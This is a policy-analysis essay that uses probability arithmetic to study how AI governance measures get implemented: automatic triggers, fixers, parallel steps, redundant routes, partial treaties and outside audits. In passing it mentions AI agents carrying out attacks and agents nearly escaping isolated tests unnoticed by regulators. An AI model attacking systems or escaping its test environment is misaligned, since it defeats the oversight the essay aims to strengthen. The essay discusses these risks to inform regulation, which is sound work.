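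Such rules shift the need for a chain of agreements from a policy's supporters to its opponents. Suppose a regulator needs five agreements to start a new duty, and each has a 0.80 chance of being reached. The duty then begins with probability 0.33. If the statute instead starts the duty on a fixed date, and opponents need five agreements at 0.80 to stop it, they succeed with probability 0.33 and the duty begins with probability 0.67. The actors and their odds are the same, but delay or indifference now leaves the duty in place.

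Some of the fixed dates in the European AI Act held, but legislators postponed the one for high-risk systems when the standards and national authorities were not ready. A rule that takes effect by default is safer if it makes sense even when nobody has prepared for it.

Some governments have tried to force an agreement by setting an unpleasant default. In 2011 the US Congress asked a committee to find at least $1.2 trillion in savings and provided for automatic spending cuts if it failed. The committee still did not reach an agreement. Congress delayed the cuts by two months and let them begin in March 2013, but later majorities disliked the spending limits and raised them several times.

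Triggers are especially attractive for structural AI risk if institutions really are losing their will to act. In the earlier eight-link chain, one link is attempted each year, and each link's chance of success starts at 0.95 and falls by three percentage points a year. The chain's overall chance was 0.25. If the first law makes the last four links automatic, the overall chance rises to 0.67. A law that does so much would probably be harder to pass, but even if its own chance drops from 0.95 to 0.60, the overall chance is still 0.42, provided that nobody repeals the automatic part.

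The hard part of writing an automatic rule is choosing its trigger. The Illinois audit duty is triggered by the developer's revenue, so no official has to designate the company. There is no equally simple measure of human influence. A legislature could provide for a tax on AI revenue that begins if labour's share of national income falls below a certain level, but that share also moves with the business cycle, so the tax might begin automatically for reasons unrelated to AI.

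### Powers that somebody already has

Using an existing legal power is quicker than obtaining a new one. A government can put conditions on the AI systems it buys, and a regulator can apply existing fraud or discrimination law to an AI system's decisions. The suggestion that the European Commission treat the agents' attacks as a failure of risk assessment also relies on existing powers.

Making a rule under an existing power removes the vote in the legislature but can weaken a later link. Zeckhauser (1981), in *Preferred Policies When There is a Concern for Probability of Adoption*, divides a policy's chance of success into the chances that it passes, that an agency implements it and that it survives in court. In an invented example, a new statute might have chances of 0.30, 0.80 and 0.95, or 0.23 overall. A rule under an existing power needs no vote, so its first factor is 1. Lawyers will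 dispute whether the power covers the rule, so its chance of surviving in court might be only 0.60. If its chance of implementation is also 0.80, its overall chance is 0.48, about twice that of the statute.

However, an official can usually undo alone what a predecessor did alone. President Biden's order on AI lasted fifteen months, while the agencies' AI inventories, which Congress had written into law, outlived it. A sponsor might therefore use an existing power first and seek a statute later, once agencies are used to the duty and can show what it involves.

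### Someone to repair the links

Bardach thought good design could prevent only some of the problems in carrying out a policy, and that someone would have to deal with the rest as they came up. He called this person a *fixer*, someone powerful who monitors a policy after it passes and steps in when a link breaks. His main example was Frank Lanterman, a California legislator who co-sponsored a 1967 law restricting involuntary commitment to mental hospitals and then spent years holding departments and counties to it.

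A fixer leaves the number of links unchanged but makes refusals less final. If a clearance comes through with probability *p*, and the fixer can reverse a refusal with probability *f*, the combined chance is

p + (1 − p)f

With p = 0.95 and f = 0.80, this is 0.99. The chance of obtaining all 70 clearances rises from 0.028 to 0.495, which is higher than the 0.40 for 18 packages but lower than Bowen's 0.60 for ten.

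The fixer needs power over the people who refuse, which EDA's task force in Oakland lacked. Chief AI officers in American agencies are better placed, but most also hold another senior post, so they have little time to chase missing documents. Legislators have the power but not much incentive, since voters tend to notice a new law more than years of work on an old one.

Relying on one person also introduces a common cause of failure. Suppose the fixer has a 0.70 chance of staying until the end and a 0.30 chance of leaving at the outset. The programme's chance of success is then 0.35. A successor with the same authority would recover most of the loss, so it is better to attach the role to an office than to an enthusiastic individual.

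### A weaker policy with better odds

A sponsor can also remove clearances by asking for less. Zeckhauser's rule is to choose the policy with the highest product of net benefit and chance of adoption. Suppose a licensing scheme for AI developers would be worth 100 and needs ten clearances at 0.90 each, while a duty to report incidents would be worth 60 and needs only four. The scheme has an expected value of 35 and the reporting duty 39, so the weaker policy is the better choice. Adding a provision that requires another clearance with chance *p* is worthwhile only if it multiplies the policy's value by more than 1/*p*. If the chance is 0.90, the provision must raise the policy's value by more than about 11 percent, and if it is 0.50, the provision must more than double it.

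Zeckhauser drew on ten American environmental proposals from 1970 to 1977. All those that passed did something to soften the losses of the people hurt most, and those that failed did less on average. The controls on strip mining are the clearest case of shortening a chain. Two bills died in the House Rules Committee in 1976 despite general support in Congress. The version that passed in 1977 applied only to coal, and the copper industry stopped opposing it. The bill also gave grants to the states and exempted small operators until 1979. This is weak evidence that any one of these changes helped the bill pass, because by then a new administration favoured it, and the mining industry, facing a fourth attempt, thought some law was inevitable.

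Whether to settle for less also depends on what the sponsor can do after a defeat. If the licensing scheme fails and the sponsor can then try the reporting duty at no loss, starting with the scheme has an expected value of about 61, compared with 51 for the reverse order. The ambitious policy should come first unless the delay would destroy about two thirds of the second attempt's value. This assumes that the first defeat doesn't otherwise harm the second attempt, and that the sponsor stops at the first success.

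Zeckhauser expects a sponsor's best first step to be more modest when further steps can follow a success, because a large step risks ending the whole effort. But his models assume that each gain is secure once made. Governments and companies have already withdrawn several AI commitments, so a sponsor who plans to reach a goal in five steps should allow for one of them being reversed.

A long phase-in can make an ambitious policy easier to accept. Zeckhauser observes that companies may discount the future at about 15 percent a year and environmentalists at perhaps 3 percent. At those rates, $100 ten years from now counts as a $25 cost to the company and a $74 benefit to the environmentalist, so both may prefer a strict rule in ten years to a moderate one now. A long phase-in works poorly against a danger that might arrive before the rule takes effect, and opponents have many opportunities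 to change a distant date.

Another of his devices, deliberate vagueness, can shorten the chain when a bill is being passed but lengthen it when the law is carried out. If companies lobby only against an expected loss of at least $100,000, a company named in a bill that would cost it $200,000 will fight the bill. If the bill instead lets an agency choose which of three companies bears that cost, each expects to lose about $67,000, so none of them lobbies. But the company the agency eventually picks can then fight the decision. A law that leaves open what an AI audit must check may likewise be easier to pass and harder to carry out.

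The expected-value rule is only as reliable as its estimates of a policy's chance of adoption and its value. Zeckhauser assumes that the sponsor knows how the chance of adoption varies with who gains and who loses. Alexander's objection that nobody had measured such probabilities applies to this assumption. Values are no easier to estimate. An agreement to slow AI development that covers half the leading developers may be worth far less than half as much as one that covers all of them, since the rest can carry on racing. A policy's value also depends on how long it lasts. If the statute from the earlier example would last ten years, and the rule under an existing power only three, the statute gives 2.3 expected years of protection and the rule 1.4, even though the rule is twice as likely to succeed.

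### What extra clearances are for

Every method so far treats a refusal as a loss, which is right only if the policy is good. Suppose three reviewers each make the wrong decision 10 percent of the time, independently, whether the proposal is good or bad. The results depend on how many of them have to approve:

| Approvals required | Bad proposals that pass | Good proposals that fail |
|---|---|---|
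| All three | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Any one | 27.1% | 0.1% |

The economists Raaj Kumar Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared the two extremes in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In what they call a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level. In a polyarchy, any of several units can approve it alone. Neither is better in general, because a hierarchy rejects more good projects and a polyarchy accepts more bad ones. Their *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (1988) extended the analysis to committees, where the best size and level of consensus depend partly on the cost of each further evaluation.

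The political scientist Larry Heimann applied the same distinction to NASA in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993). Launching an unsafe shuttle can kill its crew, while holding back a safe one wastes money and time. Requiring every reviewer to approve a launch makes needless delays more common, but it protects the crew, and few people would want to shorten that chain to one reviewer.

The table gives a rule for how many approvals to require. If half the proposals are good, requiring all three approvals is better than requiring two only if passing a bad proposal does more than nine times as much harm as losing a good one. If nine in ten are good, the harm has to be more than 81 times as great. A decision to release a model that might help people make weapons could plausibly meet that standard. A duty to report incidents almost certainly could not, because a legislature can repeal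 a bad reporting rule.

This comparison also has to include the harm caused by delay. If companies are steadily replacing human decisions, losing a good proposal does not keep things as they are, though it is often described that way. A year later, the situation is worse than the one the reviewers thought they were preserving.

The protection also depends on the reviewers making different mistakes. If all three rely on the same briefing, and it is wrong 10 percent of the time, a bad proposal can pass 10 percent of the time however many of them sign. The second and third signatures then only add delay. A clearance is worth keeping if the person who gives it knows something the others don't, or would be hurt by a mistake that the others could ignore. By this test, Oakland needed fewer procedural approvals and one much stronger approval, from somebody who could withhold the airline's money until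 it had hired the unemployed.

Some clearances are valuable even when the reviewer is no wiser than anyone else. People who have had a say in a decision are more likely to accept it when they lose, and an actor the sponsor bypasses may later challenge the decision with a lawsuit or a new majority. Removing clearances also concentrates power in whoever remains. This matters especially for gradual disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues argue that states serve people partly because they need people's cooperation. A government able to tax, restrict or seize AI systems without anyone's consent could act quickly against the danger, but it would then have less reason to listen to its citizens. A sponsor can cut a second signature from the same ministry with little of this risk, but cutting votes, juries or appeals would remove some of the ways the state still depends on its citizens.

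Needing fewer partners may also have a practical drawback. If Alexander is right that successful implementation can require organisations to depend on each other, removing an actor also removes its reason to help. EDA could have avoided all the Port of Oakland's clearances by building the hangar itself. It would then have had to find a tenant, run the building and deal with the city without the local organisation that most wanted the project finished.

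## Running steps side by side and opening alternative routes

EDA could not have removed every link of the Oakland chain, because somebody had to build the hangar and somebody had to hire workers. But it could have negotiated the hiring commitments while the Port's engineers were still drawing up plans, or offered wage subsidies to other employers in case World Airways hired nobody.

People often call both concurrent steps and alternative routes "parallel", but the two work differently. *Concurrent steps* are steps that a policy needs and that actors take at the same time. Early hiring talks would have saved months, but Oakland would still not have got its jobs if the airline had refused. *Alternative routes* are separate chains to the same end, any one of which is enough. Subsidies for other employers would have given the unemployed another chance of work whatever the airline did.

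### A race against a closing window

Running steps at the same time helps when a policy has to be finished before something changes, such as the government or the state of a technology. Suppose a policy needs ten steps that take six months each on average, nobody refuses any of them, and the window for completing the policy stays open for four years on average. Assume also that the length of each step and of the window follows an exponential distribution, so the chance that a step finishes or the window closes next week doesn't depend on how long that step has taken or the window has been open.

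A step under way then finishes at a rate of 2 per year, and the window closes at a rate of 0.25 per year. The step finishes first with probability 2 / (2 + 0.25), or 8/9. If the sponsor takes the steps in turn, all ten have to win this race:

(8/9)¹⁰ = 0.31

If all ten steps start together, the first completion comes much sooner because it can be any of the ten. While *k* steps remain unfinished, completions arrive at a rate of 2k per year, so the next one comes before the window closes with probability 2k / (2k + 0.25), or k / (k + 0.125). Multiplying these probabilities for every *k* from 1 to 10 gives a 0.70 probability that all ten steps finish in time. The average time to finish all ten falls from five years to just under 18 months.

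Most real policies lie somewhere between these extremes, with batches of steps that can run together but have to wait for the batch before:

| Arrangement of the ten steps | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|
| One after another | 0.31 |
| Five batches of two | 0.41 |
| Two batches of five | 0.58 |
| All together | 0.70 |

Running steps in parallel helps even more when the window has a known closing date. If the window closes after exactly four years, like a fixed parliamentary term, ten steps taken one after another have a 0.28 probability of finishing in time, while ten steps run in parallel have a probability above 0.99. The gain is smaller with an exponential window because it could close as soon as next month, too early for any schedule to finish.

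Running the steps in parallel doesn't make refusals less likely. If each step also has a 0.90 chance of agreement, the chance that all ten are agreed is 0.35 whether they run in sequence or in parallel. Combined with the chance of winning the race, the overall chance of success is 0.11 in sequence and 0.24 in parallel.

The faster schedule also wastes more work when it fails. A sponsor who takes the ten steps in turn can stop at the first refusal and, ignoring the window, will attempt between six and seven on average, while one who starts them all at once attempts all ten. Simultaneous requests also mean that nobody can be encouraged to agree by someone else's earlier agreement.

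### Steps that have to wait

A step can start early only if it doesn't need another step's output. American agencies could not plan how to follow a White House memo that did not exist. Similarly, a company cannot test its product against a standard that nobody has written, which is partly why the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems.

In the Illinois audit chain, auditors can recruit and train while officials settle what an audit must check. The audit duty starts just under 18 months after the law was signed. If each step took a year, doing one after the other would overrun the deadline by about six months, while doing both at once would leave almost six months to spare. Even if the final rules made a third of the training useless, the auditors could repeat that third and be ready after 16 months. The METR employees now working inside Anthropic are in effect training early, since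 they are learning what an auditor can see at a developer before any rule specifies where auditors must look.

There is little room to run the later links of that chain side by side, because access, findings, penalties and corrections each depend on the one before. Not counting the link that only keeps the law in force, the chain has seven steps. At six months each and with the same four-year window, the steps have a 0.44 probability of finishing in time if they run one after another, and only 0.46 if the first two run together.

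Amodei's plan to slow AI development gains more from running steps side by side, because most of its steps do not depend on each other's results. In the same year, developers can let evaluators in, negotiate a limit among themselves, help Congress draft a law and support talks with China. Only two of the six steps have to wait. Evaluators need access before they can report, and developers will not slow down until they have a limit they trust. With the same invented timings, the plan finishes with probability 0.49 if all six steps run in turn, and 0.62 if four run together before the other two run in turn. Some diplomatic work, such as developing verification methods, is also worth starting before anyone is ready to agree. These methods take time to develop, and if negotiators wait for political goodwill before starting, it may run out while engineers work out how to count chips.

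### One success out of several

For alternative routes with chances p₁, p₂ and so on, the sponsor fails only if every route fails. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If three independent routes each have a 0.30 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.66, even though each route is more likely to fail than succeed. No schedule for the steps of a single chain can raise the chance of success in this way.

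The case for building government this way goes back to the political scientist Martin Landau, who opened *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) by describing an emergency landing. His aircraft's rudder had gone wrong, and the pilot compensated with other parts of the plane. Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable because it is redundant, meaning that it has more than one way to do the same job. Administrative reformers of his time instead wanted one agency for each task and no overlap. Landau used a theorem of the mathematician John von Neumann to argue that "arithmetic increases in redundancy" bring "geometric increases in reliability". The passage is reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post about military purchasing.

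If each route independently has a 0.30 chance of success, the chance that every route fails falls from 0.70 with one route to 0.49 with two, 0.34 with three and 0.24 with four. Each added route multiplies the risk of total failure by 0.70, so a sponsor gains less from each one: 21 percentage points from the second, about 15 from the third and 10 from the fourth.

Splitting the same staff among several routes can cancel the gain from having more routes. If three independent routes each have a 0.11 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.30, the same as for a single route with a 0.30 chance. A campaign that spreads too few people across many routes may therefore do no better than one that puts them all on its best option.

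Acquisition Talk adds that a second supplier can reveal mistakes that the first has no reason to notice. By its figures, the Department of Defense paid an average of more than $400 million per rocket launch before SpaceX showed that a launch could cost under $100 million. Similarly, a second evaluator testing the same AI model could reveal that the first was too lenient.

Engineers have methods for deciding where to put redundancy. *The arrogance of optimism* (Landau and Chisholm, 1988) recommends two of them to public managers. The first is to take each component in turn and work out how its failure would affect the whole system. The second is to start from a disaster and work back to the combinations of small failures that could cause it. Managers can then add backups where a single failure would be ruinous. For this reason, a Boeing 747 has three inertial navigation systems but not three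 of every component.

The same reasoning applies to a policy chain. Suppose seven of the eight audit links each have a 0.90 chance of success and the last, a less dangerous industry, has a 0.30 chance. The whole chain then has a 0.14 chance. Adding an equally good backup for one of the strong links raises this to 0.16. Adding a second independent way of changing how the industry competes, also with a 0.30 chance, raises it to 0.24. Sponsors will often be tempted to back up a strong link instead, because adding another auditor is much easier than finding another way to change competition.

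Landau and Chisholm also give an example of what happens without slack. Chrysler got rid of its stock of spare parts to save money, and a strike soon idled 21,000 workers at plants that were not themselves on strike. The example is persuasive about the danger but leaves out how much Chrysler had saved before the strike. Landau and Chisholm say openly that they are playing down economic efficiency, so readers have to account for those savings themselves.

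### How redundancy has worked in practice

Public transport provides an early test of redundancy. *Redundancy in Public Transit* compared how American cities ran or planned their services. In the San Francisco Bay Area, separate agencies ran buses and trains in some of the same areas. The bus agency had two long strikes, and the rail agency had mechanical trouble and labour disputes. Because the agencies were almost completely independent, one could keep running when the other stopped, and the combined service was more reliable than either alone.

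Washington, D.C. had a single transit operator, yet it was more reliable than expected, largely because its engineers had chosen a conservative design. It also saved several million dollars a year by dropping bus routes that ran beside the railway. But its managers concentrated on finishing the rail system and neglected the ageing buses for years. In Minneapolis–St. Paul, two agencies drew up rival transit plans. This gave the state legislature a real choice and produced a design that neither agency had started with, though the argument became very personal.

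These cases support Landau on the whole, but the three regions also differed in equipment and politics, so we cannot tell how much of the difference in their results came from redundancy. Washington's result suggests that one well-built route can work about as well as two mediocre ones.

When the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake closed the San Francisco Bay Bridge, drivers switched to other bridges and commuters to the rail tunnel under the bay. ACCESS Magazine's *Redundancy* stresses that the tunnel had a huge amount of spare capacity. A backup that is already full is no help, and neither is a regulator that has the legal power to replace another but no staff to do it.

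The formula treats each route's chance of success as fixed, but people may work less hard when they know that somebody else is doing the same job. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) uses a game-theoretic model, in which agencies choose their own policies and levels of effort, to show that several agencies can do worse than one. For example, a lone auditor who feels responsible might catch a serious fault with probability 0.80. If two auditors each count on the other and each one's chance drops to 0.50, the probability that at least one of them catches it is 0.75.

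In Ting's model, redundancy helps most when the agencies want something different from the politician who employs them, and less if even one of them largely shares the politician's aims. It may also be unnecessary if the politician can take the task away from an agency that does it badly. For AI audits, this means that having several auditors matters less if a regulator can easily replace a poor one. If the developer hires and fires the auditors, the threat of dismissal encourages them to please the developer, so a second auditor whom the developer did not choose is more useful.

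Overlap also burdens the people who have to deal with it. *Bureaucratic redundancy and administrative burden* (2025), a study of public-private partnerships in China by Xiong, Wang and colleagues, found that contractors faced higher compliance costs where more bureaucratic bodies overlapped, though the relationship was not linear. *Redundant Accountability*, which deals with agencies that must account for the same conduct to a ministry, a board and outside evaluators, weighs such burdens against the possible gain in reliability. An AI developer that has to file three versions of the same safety report would have some reason to complain, and the work may fall on engineers who could otherwise be fixing faults.

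Duplicates can also fail together. One DC-10 airliner lost all three of its hydraulic systems at once, which engineers had considered practically impossible. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) uses this case to question how independent such systems ever are.

### Many small programmes or one large one

Elinor Bowen suggested dividing a programme into independent parts. Dividing Oakland's 70 clearances this way could give seven projects of ten clearances each. If the probability of getting each clearance is 0.80, a project gets all ten with probability 0.107. The probability that all seven projects fail is 0.45, so at least one succeeds with probability 0.55.

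The chance that all seven succeed is still about one in six million. Separating them makes it more likely that at least one succeeds, because a dispute over training no longer stops a marine terminal. Whether that partial success is worth having depends on what the terminal does by itself.

The parts also have to be separate. In Oakland, nearly everything needed EDA's money. If all seven projects share two of their ten clearances, a refusal of either one stops them all, and the chance of at least one success falls from 0.55 to 0.46.

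Bowen then compared three ways of using a fixed budget of twenty attempts, again at 0.80 each:

| Use of the twenty attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| One large programme with twenty clearances, one try at each | 0.012 |
| Two small programmes with ten clearances each, one try at each | 0.20 |
| One small programme with ten clearances, two tries at each | 0.665 |

The large programme would have to be worth about 58 times as much as the small one to justify using the budget on it. The gap between the second and third lines is more surprising, because both include a spare attempt for every clearance. When the attempts are split between two separate programmes, one refusal makes the rest of that programme's agreements worthless. If they all belong to one programme, a spare attempt can make up for a refusal, and the other agreements still count.

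A sponsor could do better still by saving extra tries for whichever clearance is still missing. Asking twice at every clearance wastes a try whenever the first answer was yes. With the saved tries, the sponsor would get ten agreements within twenty attempts more than 99.9 percent of the time.

All this assumes that a second request has the same 0.80 chance as the first, which is doubtful after a refusal. If gatekeepers never change their minds, a second request leaves the single small programme at its original 0.107 chance, and two programmes with different gatekeepers are the better choice at 0.20. A sponsor should persist with one programme if it expects more than about 26 percent of refusals to turn into agreements on a second request, and otherwise spread its efforts.

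### Remedies that work only together

Dividing a policy into parts helps only if a part is useful without the others. Suppose a policy has three parts: a tax on AI revenue, a limit on AI companies' political spending, and a requirement that people make the final decision in courts and welfare offices. Suppose also that each part has an independent 0.30 chance of succeeding. If any one of them is enough, the policy's chance of success is 0.66. That chance falls to 0.22 if two are needed, and to 0.03 if all three are needed.

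The lowest figure may apply to gradual disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another. But a remedy's effects could also spread between these areas. A limit on political spending would make it harder to turn wealth into legislation, and so help to protect the tax. A single measure may therefore slow the process without stopping it, which is useful if it leaves time for the next measure. Nobody has measured these effects, so it is unclear whether a partial victory would be progress or a waste of the sponsor's one opportunity.

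A limit on how fast developers may train models is of little use without a way to check compliance, because each developer will suspect the others of cheating. Evaluators can be useful without a limit, since they may notice a badly isolated test, so they can come first. A sponsor should put measures that are useless without each other into the same bill and keep the rest separate, so that opponents of one cannot defeat the others too.

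### Agreements that begin with some of the parties

An agreement can take effect before every party has joined. Suppose six AI developers each have an independent 0.60 chance of accepting a limit. The probability that all six accept is 0.05, but the probability that at least four accept is 0.54. A sponsor can therefore make an agreement more than ten times as likely to take effect by writing it to start with any four members and let the others join later.

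Treaties have long used such thresholds. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on substances that damage the ozone layer could take effect only after ratification by at least eleven parties that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption. Without the consumption requirement, eleven small consumers could have brought it into force without protecting the ozone layer. The protocol took effect in January 1989. Members also restricted trade in these substances with countries outside the agreement, which gave those countries a reason to join, and every member of the United Nations eventually did.

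An AI agreement would need a similar measure of weight, such as a share of the computing power used to train the most capable models. The small number of leading developers makes this easier. Schwab and colleagues note that companies in the United States and China build most of these models. But a developer outside the agreement can benefit from it without accepting its limits, and can also overtake the members and frighten them into leaving. An agreement among a subset of developers is stable only if the members are far enough ahead of outsiders, or can penalize them heavily enough, to tolerate a few of them.

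Each member can also make its promise conditional, such as by agreeing to slow down if three named rivals do the same. Nobody then has to move first, which reduces the risk of being the only careful company. But the conditions have to be compatible. If every company names the one rival that will never sign, none of them will slow down, however willing they sound.

A missing signature does much less damage to a voluntary agreement when a law backs it. After the EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025, Meta refused to sign, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The scheme continued because the AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign, and the code is only one way to show that they comply.

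Starting early with a few members lets those members set the terms. The Council of Europe's convention on AI can take effect after five ratifications, including three by the organisation's own members. Schwab and colleagues report that eleven outside states helped to negotiate it, five of them Latin American, but none from Africa or from South, Southeast or continental East Asia. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the responsible committee only in 2025, after the text was final. Countries that had no part in writing the rules may see little reason to adopt them.

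An early, partial agreement could also prepare for a wider one later. Researchers at Chatham House, as summarised by Schwab and colleagues, expect serious global coordination to become possible only after an AI crisis that crosses borders, and then only where institutions already exist to build on. If they are right, countries that make a small agreement now can work out how to exchange incident reports and verify claims while larger countries are uninterested, and have something ready for them to join after a crisis.

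### Routes to an outside check

Suppose the aim is for a competent outsider to examine how each leading developer tests its AI agents, with enough backing that the developer fixes what the outsider finds. Several routes could lead there, and they are exposed to different risks:

| Route | Who can start it | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| State audit laws | Any large state | A federal law that overrides them all |
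| Federal conditions on purchases | The White House | A change of priorities or president |
| Insurers' conditions | Insurers | Exclusion of AI from cover, or developers going without |
| Access granted voluntarily | One developer | The developer's own change of mind |
| Duties under the EU AI Act | Already law | Another postponement, or a dispute over scope |

Illinois is the only state that requires an audit so far, so California and New York are alternative routes only to published frameworks and incident reports. The federal government could also block all three states' laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

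Suppose three states had audit laws, each with a 0.80 chance of surviving its own state's politics, and all three depended on the federal government leaving state laws alone, which had a probability of 0.70. The chance that at least one law survives would be 0.69. A fourth state would add only about half a percentage point. A European route with a 0.40 chance of producing the same check, unaffected by Congress, would raise the total to 0.82. Even that may be too high, because American pressure on the EU over its technology rules could weaken both routes at once.

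A European or Illinois rule can be enough by itself only if it changes what a developer does everywhere. Schwab and colleagues describe a disagreement about whether this happens. On one view, a developer can sell the same model worldwide and prepare fuller documents only for strict markets, so the rule changes only the paperwork there. On the other, the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, and building a different model for each market costs too much. Properly isolating a test fits the second view, since an isolated agent cannot reach outside computers in any jurisdiction. But a rule that people must review welfare decisions protects only those who live where it applies, so winning it in one country does not remove the need to win it in others.

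Insurers could demand an audit before covering a developer or its customers, much as they ask about sprinklers before insuring a factory. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up launched in 2025, wants to combine insurance with audits against its own standard. Other insurers have been avoiding the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. Excluding a risk takes an insurer much less work than inspecting it, so insurance will probably remain a weak route to audits unless a law or a large customer requires developers to have cover.

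Buyers can require outside testing more directly, through their contracts. The White House's April 2025 memo on purchasing AI already directs federal agencies to include contract terms on how suppliers use government data. Adding a term on outside testing would not need a vote in Congress. But it would depend on the same administration as any federal effort to override state laws, so the contract term and the state laws could fail for the same reason. Banks and hospitals could write similar terms without depending on the administration, provided that enough of them asked for the same thing and no rival supplier offered to sell without the testing.

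One actor alone can take some of these steps, as Anthropic did when it gave METR access. Countries that host no leading developer can also act alone. Schwab and colleagues argue that these countries can close gaps in their own rules before the world agrees on which AI capabilities to prohibit. Four in five of the bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped had mandates older than general-purpose AI regulation. A government can often use such a body sooner than it can create a new one, but the old mandate may cover the businesses that use a model and not the company that built it.

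Several routes can also miss the same problems, even when they depend on different governments. Earlier research cited by Schwab and colleagues compared incident reporting in California and the EU. The two define reportable harm differently, so one might catch an incident that the other misses. But the research found that neither requires near misses to be reported or has a way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. Schwab and colleagues found the same gaps across their twenty jurisdictions. If a developer's agents nearly escape from a test ten times and do no damage, all of these systems could work as intended without any regulator learning about it.
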